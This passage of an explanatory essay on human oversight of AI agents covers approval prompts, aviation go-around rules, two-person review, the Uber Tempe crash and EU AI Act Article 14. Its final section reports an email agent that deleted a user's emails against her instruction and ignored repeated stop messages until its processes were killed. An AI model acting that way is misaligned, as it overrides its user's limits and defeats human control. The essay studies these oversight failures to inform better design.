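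Participants could flag suspicious messages throughout, but 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones. The dismissible warning changed people's choices but didn't significantly increase flagging. Li and colleagues measured what people noticed rather than what they decided, so they may have underestimated how much their warnings helped.

### Three methods that failed in psychiatry

A study of mental health emergencies by Vejandla and colleagues (2026) challenges cognitive forcing more strongly. In it, 373 participants received biased AI recommendations while judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, three forcing methods failed to reduce the effect of the bias, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking (a low "need for cognition").

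The result limits what Buçinca's experiment can support, because cognitive forcing evidently doesn't protect people from every kind of bad advice. Bias may be especially hard to catch, because a recommendation about one patient can look reasonable and the bias may become visible only when somebody compares patients. Thinking longer about a single case doesn't supply that comparison. A question about the current step has the same weakness when a violation builds up over several steps.

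Given the finding about need for cognition, the people who most need an approval prompt to make them think may answer it with the least thought. A prompt that works on average could therefore have little effect on the least careful operators.

### Would stated reasons become routine?

Mitchell and colleagues propose that agents ask people for their reasoning before consequential approvals. For example, an agent could ask "what assumption does this approval rest on?" or what evidence would change the person's mind. They also suggest that users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Their paper doesn't test whether the questions work.

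In the staff survey case, an operator who is asked about assumptions at step seven might type "the data are anonymous". That assumption is wrong, but the operator could type it and approve the step a second later without questioning it. The question works if writing the answer makes them wonder whether it's true.

A more specific question would be harder to answer without checking. If the question were how many people work in the smallest department, the operator would have to look and would find the two lawyers. But whoever wrote that question would already have to know that small departments are a risk, and could then have the software check for them automatically. Ghosh and colleagues' method might avoid this problem by using a language model to write questions about the assumptions in each step. For step five, one answer option might be that deleting names is enough to make comments anonymous.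 The model could overlook the same risk as the agent, so nobody should rely on it to catch everything.

Answers would probably become routine if people had to give them often. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is dangerous and each answer takes 20 seconds. The operator would spend more than five and a half hours explaining why they approved harmless prompts for each dangerous one. They would soon find an answer that always lets them continue, such as "needed for the task", and it would be true nearly every time.

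Mitchell and colleagues would ask the operator a question only at high-stakes moments, which makes their proposal much more practical. If 2% of actions prompted a question, and all the dangerous ones were among them, the operator would write 20 answers for every dangerous action, and could plausibly write all 20 carefully. But the benefit depends on the software picking the right moments, because an action it misclassified as minor would get no question.

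None of these experiments measured whether people keep giving thoughtful answers when they must respond to many approval requests. Ghosh's participants reviewed five plans, and Li's completed three tasks. The people who had to reply to Poonsiriwong's warnings did so about 13 times, but the paper doesn't report whether their replies became shorter or less useful. Some of Anthropic's testers answered many more prompts, but they never had to give a reason.

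Research on security warnings, which Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite, shows that people pay less attention to a warning as it repeats, and that changing its appearance slows the decline. People may also pay less attention to repeated questions. Varying the questions might slow that decline, and would at least make it harder to reuse an answer.

To check whether answers have become routine, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that organisations track whether operators spend less time on each review while approving as much as before, and plant known errors to see whether operators catch them. A missed error could lead to a break or a change of task. The researchers acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to whatever an employer measures. An operator who knows the software records review time can leave the prompt open while doing something else. A planted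 error is harder to game because the operator has to find it.

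## Why pilots rarely abandon an unstable landing approach

People in those experiments had to decide for themselves how much doubt was enough to stop. Airline pilots instead follow their airline's written rules, which specify the speeds, heights and settings at which they must abandon a landing, climb away and try again. Pilots call this a go-around. Crews go around on about 3% of the approaches that break these rules and land on the rest.

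### An approach that is nearly within limits

Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, reprint the guidelines of the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent organisation for aviation safety. An approach is stabilised when the aircraft is on the right path and needs only small corrections, the wheels and flaps are set for landing, the engines are giving suitable power and the checklists are complete. The aircraft must also descend no faster than 1,000 feet per minute and fly between its reference landing speed and 20 knots above it. The approach must be stabilised by 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud and by 500 feet in clear weather. If it isn't, or if it becomes unstable lower down, the crew must immediately abandon the landing and go around.

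In an invented example, an aircraft approaches the runway in clear weather. Its reference speed is 130 knots, so its limit is 150. One pilot flies while the other monitors the instruments and calls out deviations. According to Blajev and Curtis, for each nautical mile, an aircraft that is set for landing typically descends 300 feet and loses 10 to 20 knots.

| Height | The monitoring pilot's call | Why it seems correctable | What the rule requires |
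|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ft | "Speed" (170 knots) | At 15 knots per mile, the speed will be 145 by 500 feet | Continue (in cloud, go around) |
| 500 ft | "Speed" (153 knots) | The aircraft has lost only 10 knots per mile, but will be within the limit in about seven seconds | Go around |
| 400 ft | "Power" (engines still at idle) | The engines should respond within about eight seconds, by 300 feet | Go around |

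If the aircraft is three knots over the limit for a stable approach at 500 feet, the crew may continue because the excess speed is shrinking. In Aviation Week's *Three Steps to Stabilized Approaches, Part 2*, a pilot describes continuing for much the same reason, knowing that the aircraft would be completely stable at 400 feet, 100 feet below the required height.

The same reasoning can lead a crew to continue a much more unstable approach. In March 2000, air traffic control brought Southwest Airlines Flight 1455 in high and fast towards Burbank, California. *Pressing the Approach* (Berman and Dismukes, Flight Safety Foundation, 2006) reports that at 1,000 feet, where the airline required a stabilised approach, the Boeing 737 was far above its path, more than 50 knots too fast and descending at more than three times the desired rate. An automatic warning repeatedly announced "SINK RATE" and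 "PULL UP", but the captain thought he could still complete the landing. The aircraft touched down near the normal point at 182 knots, more than 40 knots too fast, crashed through a fence at the end of the runway and stopped near a service station. Two passengers were seriously injured.

### How often crews go around, and what they say about it

Blajev and Curtis report that 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable and that about 3% of these end in a go-around. Out of 1,000 approaches, about 40 would be unstable, and the crew would go around in about one of those. Crews also go around for other reasons, such as an instruction from a controller. In data from almost 500,000 flights, they went around about once in 340 approaches.

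The rate doesn't seem to have changed much since. AIN's *Go-Arounds Are Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026) gives 3% to 5%, but it cites historical data from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rather than a new measurement. The figure also depends on what counts as unstable. Most airlines require a go-around when an approach exceeds one limit, while the FAA's data programme counts an approach as unstable only when it exceeds more than two. If crews also continue after milder breaches, as seems likely, they follow their airlines' rule less than 3% of the time.

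To find out why, Blajev and Curtis's project surveyed 2,340 pilots online. If pilots had recently abandoned one unstable approach and continued another, the survey randomly assigned them to recall their latest event of one kind or the other. The table shows average scores on a scale from 1 to 6.

| | Recalled a go-around | Recalled continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the instability as risky or unmanageable | 4.20 | 2.36 |
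| Anticipated a go-around | 4.11 | 3.29 |
| Expected the company to support a go-around | 5.06 | 4.95 |
| Clear weather | 73% | 85% |
| Wind shear | 20% | 13% |
| Contaminated runway (such as water or ice) | 12% | 6% |
| Felt afterwards that the decision was right | 5.74 | 3.51 |

Before the decision, pilots who continued and pilots who abandoned the landing differed most in how dangerous the approach seemed to them. Blajev and Curtis conclude that those who continued were less aware of the threats. But these pilots also had better weather and better runways, so some of them may have correctly judged that their approach was less dangerous. Random assignment can't remove this difference, because it made the pilots in the two groups similar but not the approaches they remembered. Pilots may also remember an approach as riskier because they abandoned it. The groups made up 16% and 36% of the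 sample, and Blajev and Curtis don't explain why they were so unequal.

When asked what had influenced them, pilots who continued an unstable approach rated their experience highest (2.68 out of 4), followed by the crew's competence (2.18). They gave lower ratings to pressure from peers (1.81), from schedules and connections (1.60) and from the company (1.25). They mostly described feeling confident rather than coerced. Fewer than half said the crew had discussed going around.

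Many pilots who continued an unstable approach later regretted it, although they generally described the landing as normal. They also tended to think their company's criteria were unrealistic. Blajev and Curtis suggest that this view may partly be a rationalisation, which pilots then carry into the next unstable approach.

### Plan continuation bias

Plan continuation bias is the tendency to stick with a plan when circumstances require a new one. In *Errors in Aviation Decision Making*, Orasanu and Martin (1998) examined a US government review of 37 airline accidents to which the crew had contributed. Crews had made tactical decision errors in 25 of them, and the common pattern was to continue as planned. According to SKYbrary's *Plan Continuation Bias*, almost 75% of such errors involved continuing.

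Orasanu and Martin propose four reasons. The signs of trouble may be ambiguous, especially when conditions deteriorate gradually. Crews may underestimate the risk because the same choice worked before. Safety may conflict with arriving on time. Under stress, crews may not think through what will happen next. Orasanu and Martin also suggest that a go-around may feel like a loss, which would make pilots more willing to risk a very unlikely accident to avoid a certain delay.

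Berman and Dismukes found the bias in at least nine of 19 more recent airline accidents. They add that an unstable approach creates extra work just when the crew needs time to think, and argue that overloaded crews stop asking whether the approach will work out. At Burbank, the crew had to slow the aircraft, set the flaps and descend to the right path while another aircraft was slow to leave the runway. The captain later said he had no idea how fast they were going. No cockpit display showed whether the aircraft could stop on the runway, so the pilots had to work it out from speed, height, power and other cues.

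Accident records can't show how dangerous it is to continue, because they leave out the crews who continued and landed safely. Orasanu and Martin acknowledge that nobody knows how many there were. The go-around rates give a rough idea. If 97% of crews continue, a crew that continued before an accident did what nearly any crew would have done. This fits Berman and Dismukes' view that almost all experienced pilots would be vulnerable to the same errors. But if continuing is that common, finding the bias in many accidents doesn't prove that continuing is usually a mistake.

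### The case for continuing

Most unstable approaches end safely. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports 1.32 accidents per million flights in 2025. At the rates above, crews would continue about 39,000 unstable approaches per million flights. IATA's *Examining Unstable Approaches* (2022) reports that an unstable approach contributed to 14% of accidents from 2011 to 2020. If that share still holds, about one in 210,000 continued unstable approaches contributes to an accident.

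An unneeded go-around could kill people, whereas most unneeded halts only waste time. Pilots rarely fly go-arounds, about once or twice a year on short routes and once every two or three years on long ones. One in ten go-around reports describes a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits, and go-around accidents kill more people on average than approach and landing accidents do. If every crew obeyed the rule, there would be roughly fourteen times as many go-arounds. That would reduce the number of accidents only if a go-around and the second approach together went wrong less than once in 210,000 times. Blajev and Curtis don't know whether this is the case, and list the balance of risk as a question for further research.

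They nevertheless argue that no other single decision could prevent as many accidents. About 65% of accidents happen during approach and landing, and they estimate that a go-around could have prevented 83% of these, or 54% of all accidents. The estimate is shaky because Blajev and Curtis attribute the 83% in one place to a study of runway excursions, in which aircraft leave the runway, and these are only some of the approach and landing accidents. Just over half of landing excursions also followed a stable approach, so to prevent them, crews would often have had to go around at the last moment, over the runway.

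A better argument is that the risk varies among unstable approaches, and crews judge it badly when it is high. According to IATA, unstable approaches make up about 4% of all approaches but contributed to 26% of approach and landing accidents from 2016 to 2020. On these figures, an unstable approach is about eight times as likely to end in such an accident as a stable one. A few very dangerous approaches could account for most of the added risk. Crews wouldn't need a rule if they could reliably recognize those approaches, but the captain at Burbank didn't know his speed.

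### Moving the limit to 300 feet

The Flight Safety Foundation reports that researchers on the project concluded the existing limits had become unrealistic. Blajev and Curtis therefore propose three checks. The wheels and flaps should be set by 1,000 feet, and the approach should be fully stable by 500 feet. At either height, a crew may continue if it can still meet the next requirement. If the approach isn't stable at 300 feet, the crew must go around immediately.

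Blajev and Curtis chose 300 feet partly by calculating how much height a go-around needs. In an extreme case, an aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet per minute with its engines at idle. If it takes eight seconds to start climbing, it loses 200 feet, which leaves 100 feet to spare.

The proposal lowers the compulsory height but also lowers the maximum speed, from 20 knots above the reference speed to 10. In the invented approach, the crew would have to slow from 153 knots at 500 feet to 140 at 300 feet. That means losing nearly 20 knots per mile, which is twice the current rate but just about possible. At the current rate, the aircraft would reach 300 feet at 146 knots and the crew would have to go around. So at 500 feet the crew would have to predict, under pressure, whether the aircraft will slow enough in time, which is the kind of judgment a fixed limit is supposed to replace.

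The later limit would allow many low-risk approaches to continue, and crews may respect a rule more if it applies only when they can see the danger. But they may also ignore a 300-foot limit as they now ignore the 500-foot one. Elsewhere in the survey, pilots said they could correct speed and descent rate until about 500 feet, or lower in some conditions. The proposed limit is therefore later than many of them asked for. Blajev and Curtis published the proposal for validation, and the project's review committee recommended a trial before the Foundation adopted it.

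### Warnings, no-blame policies and the second pilot

Blajev and Curtis think that automatic alerts could be the most effective measure. Honeywell's SmartLanding, for example, monitors speed, approach angle and flaps, and announces "Unstable, Unstable" if the approach is still unstable at 300 feet. An alert doesn't depend on a pilot's confidence or willingness to contradict a captain. But Blajev and Curtis don't report how much such systems raise go-around rates, and the crew at Burbank continued through repeated warnings about hitting the ground. A warning that refers directly to the landing limits might work better.

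No-blame policies promise that pilots won't be punished for going around. AIN recommends them, as do Blajev and Curtis. The survey suggests that fear of punishment isn't the main obstacle, though the policies still make sense as a safeguard. Only 4% of the pilots asked to recall continuing an unstable approach said their company reprimands pilots for going around, and most expected it to support a go-around. Fewer than half said it reprimands pilots for landing from an unstable approach. Berman and Dismukes recommend that airlines treat the limits as firm rules and collect data on how often crews break them. A couple of airlines told the project that their crews comply nearly 100% of the time. If that's accurate, the 3% rate is not inevitable, but Blajev and Curtis don't explain what those airlines do differently.

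The monitoring pilot can help because they aren't busy flying the aircraft. But at Burbank, the first officer saw that the approach was outside the limits and said nothing, because the captain was doing all he could to correct it. In a fatal accident at Little Rock in 1999, the first officer thought about telling the captain to go around, but if he did say it, he spoke too softly to be heard.

Blajev and Curtis want the monitoring pilot to make a callout at set heights on every approach, even when nothing is wrong. If pilots speak only when they see a problem, silence could mean that all is well, that they missed something or that they didn't dare to speak. At 500 feet the monitoring pilot would say "stabilized" or "not stabilized", and at 300 feet "stabilized" or "go around". The pilot flying would then answer "continue" or "go around". This lets the monitoring pilot call for a go-around,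 but the wording doesn't guarantee that the pilot flying will obey.

In the survey, 56% of pilots who went around remembered somebody prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13% of those who continued. The difference is encouraging but doesn't prove that prompts work, since somebody has to call for a go-around before it happens. In Aviation Week's *Three Steps to Stabilized Approaches, Part 3*, one pilot argues that regular calls help in a similar way, by countering the flying pilot's thought that "I can save this" and making it easier for the monitoring pilot to object. Experiments with two-person crews and automation test more directly whether a second person helps.

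### What carries over to agents

Airline crews are often judging their own flying, so a pilot who goes around may feel that they are admitting a failure of skill. The operator of an agent is judging a machine's work and has less reason to feel that way, although they may have written the instructions or approved the plan. A pilot can also correct the approach, whereas an operator may only be able to approve or refuse the next step. Stopping is usually safer for the operator too, because a paused agent can't run out of fuel as an aircraft can. The 3% go-around rate therefore can't be used to estimate how often operators would stop an agent.

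The operator is more like the first officer at Burbank than the captain. The first officer wasn't flying, knew the limits and could see that the aircraft had exceeded them, but the captain's efforts reassured him. An operator who watches an agent notice its own mistakes and work hard to fix them could be reassured in the same way.

Halt criteria are useful for agents, as they are for pilots, because people can choose them calmly before the work builds up momentum. A number makes a clear trigger, in Perez's sense. In the staff survey case, the firm could decide beforehand that nobody may share a file in which any group has fewer than five people. The operator would then have to stop the agent at step seven because the legal department has only two people, even if the agent planned to merge small departments later. The screen should always show the size of the smallest group, even when it is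 large enough, so that people can notice when the figure is missing.

Operators also have to take the criterion seriously. If they had to stop the agent whenever a file contained any personal data, they would interrupt a lot of harmless work and soon look for reasons to make exceptions.

Someone also has to check whether people follow the criterion. The project also surveyed 128 airline managers. Those who estimated how often crews across the industry go around from unstable approaches gave an average of 20%, about seven times the actual rate. For their own companies, the average estimate was 34%. A firm that uses agents could avoid overestimating how often operators follow its halt criterion by using its logs to count how often tasks met the criterion and how often operators then stopped them.

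## Giving the halt decision to a second person

If a firm's logs show that operators rarely stop the agent when they should under the criterion, the firm can add a second person. How much this helps depends on what that person has to decide. If two operators checked step seven in the staff survey case, both would find the recipients correct and approve it. The firm could instead leave the steps to one operator and ask a colleague only whether the task should continue. The colleague might never look at the recipients, but would have to find out what the file contains and what the firm promised its staff.

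In an arrangement like this, with separated decision roles, the person who decides whether to halt doesn't run the task or check its steps. But in nearly all the experiments with a second person, both people answered the same question.

### How much two people miss

Suppose two operators each miss 30% of the tasks they should halt, and either can halt a task alone. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. But people often miss the same cases. If m is each person's miss rate and r is the correlation between their misses, then:

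share missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

When the correlation r between the two operators' misses is 0, the misses are independent, and when r is 1, the two always miss the same tasks. If each operator misses 30% of tasks and r is 0.5, both miss 19.5% of tasks (0.09 + 0.105). The second operator then catches about a third of what the first one misses, compared with 70% if their misses were independent.

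Two operators' misses can be correlated even if they never speak, because some cases are harder than others. If easy and hard cases are equally common, and each operator misses 5% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones, each misses 30% overall. But they miss the same case about 15% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.3. The survey is an extremely hard case because the screen doesn't show the size of the legal department, so a third or fourth operator looking at the same screen would hardly help.

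A second operator also adds unneeded halts. If each operator halts 10% of good tasks, two independent operators halt 19%. d′ rises from 1.81 for one operator to 2.22 for the pair. If the operators' mistakes of both kinds have a correlation of 0.5, d′ rises only to 1.92, so most of the reduction in misses comes from a greater readiness to halt.

Low correlation between two reviewers' misses isn't enough either. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, the correlation between the testers' misses and the automated check's was only about 0.09, but the testers added little because they missed 86% of the commands.

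The formula doesn't describe separated roles well, because the two people look for different things. Suppose a step checker misses 30% of local violations and 95% of cumulative ones. A colleague who judges the task only as a whole misses all of the local violations and half of the cumulative ones. Two independent step checkers would miss 9% of local violations and 90% of cumulative ones, while a step checker and a task judge would miss 30% and 48%. With these invented rates, the step checker and task judge would miss fewer violations overall than two step checkers only if more than about a third of violations were cumulative.

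### Crews who shared an automated aid

In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues tested whether crews catch more automation errors than individuals do. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. Of the 144 students who took part, 48 worked alone and the rest formed 48 two-person crews.

In a simulated flight, the pilot kept the aircraft on target with a joystick and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map. An automated aid announced all but six of these events, and six times it prompted the pilot to respond when the gauges or map showed no reason to. Participants knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. In the crews, a co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring but also had arithmetic problems to solve.

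On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a crewmate did not significantly change either figure. If people alone missed about 31% of the unannounced events and crewmates' misses were independent, a crew would have missed only about 0.6 of the six. The experiment was probably large enough to detect a difference of that size.

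The aid may have made crewmates miss the same events. In another experiment in the same report, 80 students worked alone, half of them with the aid. Those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while those without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same events. Two people who both wait for the aid could therefore both miss whatever it leaves out. Crewmates may also have watched less carefully because they had a partner, but Skitka and colleagues didn't record how often each person looked at the gauges.

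The co-pilots were at a disadvantage because only the pilot could press the buttons. A co-pilot who noticed something had to tell the pilot, much like the first officer at Burbank. The participants were students, not trained crews. NASA ran a parallel study with pilots but tested them only in pairs, so it couldn't show whether two people did better than one.

Adding the word "Verify" to the aid's instructions didn't help, nor did telling participants that they must verify them. Training that explained both types of error reduced the number of wrong instructions participants followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but didn't reduce the number of unannounced events they missed.

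### When a partner makes people check less

Social loafing is when people put less effort into a shared task than they would into the same task alone. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured it in a simulated chemical plant. Their 36 participants had three tasks, including checking 144 decisions by an automated system against the underlying readings.

People who worked alone fully checked 112 decisions on average, while people who believed they shared the task with a partner checked 85. Between them, the two members of a pair covered 125 decisions, which wasn't significantly more than one person alone. Two people working independently, each checking at the solo rate, would have covered about 137. The automated system made no errors, so the experiment measured how much people checked but not whether they caught errors. It also had too few pairs to rule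 out a modest benefit from adding a second person.

Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) found that people with a partner detected 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and that the pair together did no better than one person. When participants expected feedback on their individual performance, they checked about as much as solo participants, and pairs detected more failures than individuals. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* also reports that expecting individual feedback reduced social loafing.

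These partners worked at the same time, but the second person overseeing an agent may instead review what the first has already approved. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes a 2022 study of such double checks by Cymek and Manzey. Participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Second checkers who couldn't see the first person's results checked as much as people working alone. Those who could see the results, and found that the first person was very reliable, checked much less and missed more defects. They didn't put the effort they saved into their other tasks. Even so, the pairs found more defects than individuals did.

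Cymek then repeated the comparison without the extra tasks. In two experiments with 117 people in the final samples, participants searched 320 simulated mammograms for a rotated letter E hidden in visual noise. Only 10% of the images contained one. In the first experiment, nobody saw anyone else's marks. In the second, the second inspectors saw marks that they believed came from a partner. These marks were correct for the first 240 images but left out all nine targets in the last 80.

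| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No marks passed on:** targets found, out of 9 | 3.58 | 4.47 | 4.10 | 6.38 |
| **Marks passed on:** targets found in the last 80 images, out of 9 | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 6.06 |
| **Marks passed on:** seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| **Marks passed on:** false alarms in 320 images | 1.58 | 3.84 | 0.42 | 4.28 |

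Without shared marks, pairs of inspectors found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for people working alone. The two inspectors' individual rates would give 73% if their misses were independent, so their misses were probably almost uncorrelated. This makes sense for faint letters in noise, because one person may happen to see a letter that another misses. The result is a poor guide to cases like the staff survey, where both operators lack the same fact.

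When second inspectors could see the marks, they spent less time on each image than first inspectors and raised far fewer false alarms. But they weren't significantly faster than people working alone, so this wasn't clear evidence of loafing. Cymek suggests that the other tasks in the 2022 experiments may have strengthened the effect. Operators who supervise an agent while doing their own work are in a similar position to participants in those experiments.

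### When a second checker works harder

People seem to check less mainly because their partner is reliable. In *Redundant systems influences on performance* (Conte and Jacobs, 1997), people checked a document that someone else had already reviewed. According to Cymek, they spent less time and missed more errors when the first reviewer was highly reliable, but not when the first reviewer was less reliable.

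Seeing how a partner performs appears to matter more than the partner's reputation. Cymek describes a study of ultrasound inspection in which some second inspectors learned in advance that their colleague was highly experienced. The colleague then found only 66% of the flaws, and these inspectors found as many flaws as inspectors who had not learned this. Other experiments found that people work harder to compensate for a weak partner.

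People may also try harder if somebody will see their work. Cymek's first inspectors, who knew their marks would go to a partner, spent about 1.3 seconds more on each image than people working alone, though the difference wasn't quite significant. A firm could apply this by recording each operator's decision separately and giving individual feedback. If it logs only that "the team" approved a step, neither operator has much reason to think their own check matters.

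### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

A person who reviews an agent's finished work is already the second checker, because the agent has usually checked it first. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested a similar arrangement with 42 students who searched images of circuit boards for defects. About half worked alone. The others received boards that a robot arm had apparently inspected and marked. The robot's marks were correct for the first 240 images, but it missed five defects in the last 80.

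People who worked after the robot found an average of 3.3 of these five defects and missed 34%, while people who worked alone found 4.2 and missed 15%. Both groups uncovered about the same area of each board, searched for about as long and rated their effort equally high. Cymek and colleagues suggest that those who followed the robot looked at the boards but paid less attention to what they saw.

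If that is right, a firm can't tell from viewing times or mouse movements whether a second checker is really checking. But the experiment doesn't establish that the partnership itself caused the misses. People working alone found defects throughout, whereas people who followed the robot were shown no unmarked defects in the first 240 images. They may have missed the later ones because unmarked defects had become rare, as in the research on rare targets. Both explanations apply to someone who reviews a good agent's work and will also seldom find an error the agent hasn't already corrected.

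### From two operators to one in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The crash report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows what happened after Uber replaced a two-person crew with a single operator.

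Until autumn 2017, each Uber test car carried two people. One sat in the driver's seat, watching the road and ready to take over. The other, called an event tagger, used a laptop to follow the car's path and record anything unusual. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person after installing a tablet that made tagging simpler. Uber told investigators that the change allowed it to run more test cars. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, such as Cruise, used two safety drivers.

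The remaining operator had to watch the road and the automated system, tag events on the tablet and take over in an emergency. Uber's procedure was for operators to keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and one foot over the brake pedal. The system depended on this, because Uber had designed it not to brake hard when doing so could reduce the force of a crash but not prevent it.

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up again about one second before it. With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined that a collision was imminent and left the response to the operator. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

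According to the NTSB, the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. The NTSB also blames Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and lack of measures against complacency. It concludes that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

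The report criticises Uber for removing the second operator, which increased the demands on the remaining one and reduced the safety margin. It does not conclude that a second operator would have prevented the crash. A tagger looking at a laptop could also have failed to see Herzberg.

However, a tagger might have noticed that the driver was watching her phone. The car had a camera facing the operator, but Uber rarely used the recordings to check on operators. Its reviews between April 2017 and February 2018 identified 18 operators who had broken its phone rules. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings. The NTSB concludes that removing the second operator made this weak oversight worse.

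Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018 with two people in each car. The person in the passenger seat still tagged events, but now also had to monitor the road and the system as a backup. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, lowered the maximum test speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour and allowed emergency braking. The NTSB says the second operator and attention monitoring begin to address the earlier failings in oversight. Because Uber changed so much at once, we can't tell from its later experience how much the second person contributed.

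In another change, Uber came closer to separating the roles by moving its operational safety team out of the department that ran the tests and allowing any employee to request a suspension of testing over a safety concern. A decision to suspend testing can take hours, but inside the car there was no time to consult anyone, so the driver had to brake. An agent waiting for permission to share a file can wait for a second person to decide.

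### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, decide not to use it, and remain aware of automation bias.

Knowing about automation bias can help an operator, but Skitka's training experiment suggests that this has limits. The operator might question an agent's bad advice more often but still overlook a problem the agent never mentions.

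Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Perez points out that laws of this kind rarely settle who may stop a system, when they may do so or who is accountable if nobody acts in time. Article 14 doesn't require the person with the button to be different from the person using the system.

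The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

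This rule has two people answer the same question. Under the Act's introductory recitals, one of them may be the person operating the system. Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because the system selects faces that look alike, and a close resemblance could mislead both people. The word "separately" also does not rule out the second person seeing the first one's answer. In Cymek and Manzey's 2022 experiments, second checkers were less thorough when they saw the first checker's answer.

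Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems, including remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2027 to those in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. Readers can't tell from the 2024 text alone whether the article already applies to a particular system.

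### A separate decision about an agent's task

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested giving a second person the decision to halt an AI agent, so the case for this design rests on reasoning and on evidence from other fields.

Gaube and colleagues recommend dividing oversight among people with different tasks. For example, an operator might monitor individual outputs, an expert might review borderline cases, and developers might study how the system behaves over time. They stress that organisations must assign these tasks explicitly.

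Perez describes an accident that shows what can happen when anyone can stop a machine but no one is assigned to do it. In February 2026, a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, but the man died ten days later. If a firm tells all its staff they may stop an agent, they could likewise all leave it running.

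In the staff survey case, the firm could name a colleague from outside the director's team to decide whether the file may go out. At step seven, this colleague would see the director's request, the promise of anonymity, the columns in the file and the size of the smallest department. They wouldn't see whether the operator had approved the step until they had made their own decision. The task would continue only if both the colleague and the operator approved.

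If the colleague's time costs £40 an hour, a five-minute review costs about £3.30. If a mistake by the agent could lose £5,000, the review would pay for itself by preventing that loss in more than one task in 1,500, ignoring the cost of unneeded halts. The review would be much harder to justify for an agent that only renames files.

The arrangement could also make both people less careful. The operator may check the steps less thoroughly because a colleague will make the final decision, and the colleague may assume that the operator has already checked the details. If they rely on the same summary of the agent's work, both will miss whatever it leaves out. A colleague who answers to the director will also feel the same pressure to get the file out by noon.

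A fair test would compare a pair with separated roles to a pair who both check the steps, and give each pair the same total time. It would also need good and bad tasks, and local and cumulative violations, since the benefit of separating the roles probably depends on how many of each there are.

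## Stop orders that come too late or are not obeyed

A colleague who reviews the staff survey file has time to decide because the agent is waiting. When an agent is already acting, anyone who wants to stop it has to notice the problem, decide, and send an order that takes effect. In February 2026, the user of an email agent watched it do damage and couldn't stop it. In July 2025, the user of a coding agent could have stopped it beforehand but learned of the damage only afterwards.

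### Four messages from a phone

Summer Yue directs alignment and safety research at Meta, according to Fortune (2026). She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on a Mac mini in her home and took instructions through a chat on her phone. She asked it to check an inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until she told it to, but it started deleting emails.

The blogger Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's account and described her screenshot of the chat. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the Mac mini. She later wrote to the agent that it stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs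 to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026).

Yue wrote that her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction as a result. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and compaction is when the software replaces older parts of a conversation and its data with a shorter version because they exceed that limit. Her explanation fits how such agents work, but confirming it would require seeing the shortened text. The agent later admitted that it had violated her instruction, but Yue had just reminded it of the instruction, so the admission doesn't show that the agent still had it while deleting.

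The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, and Yue said this had made her overconfident. If the test inbox never triggered compaction, she couldn't have seen the problem there, however carefully she watched.

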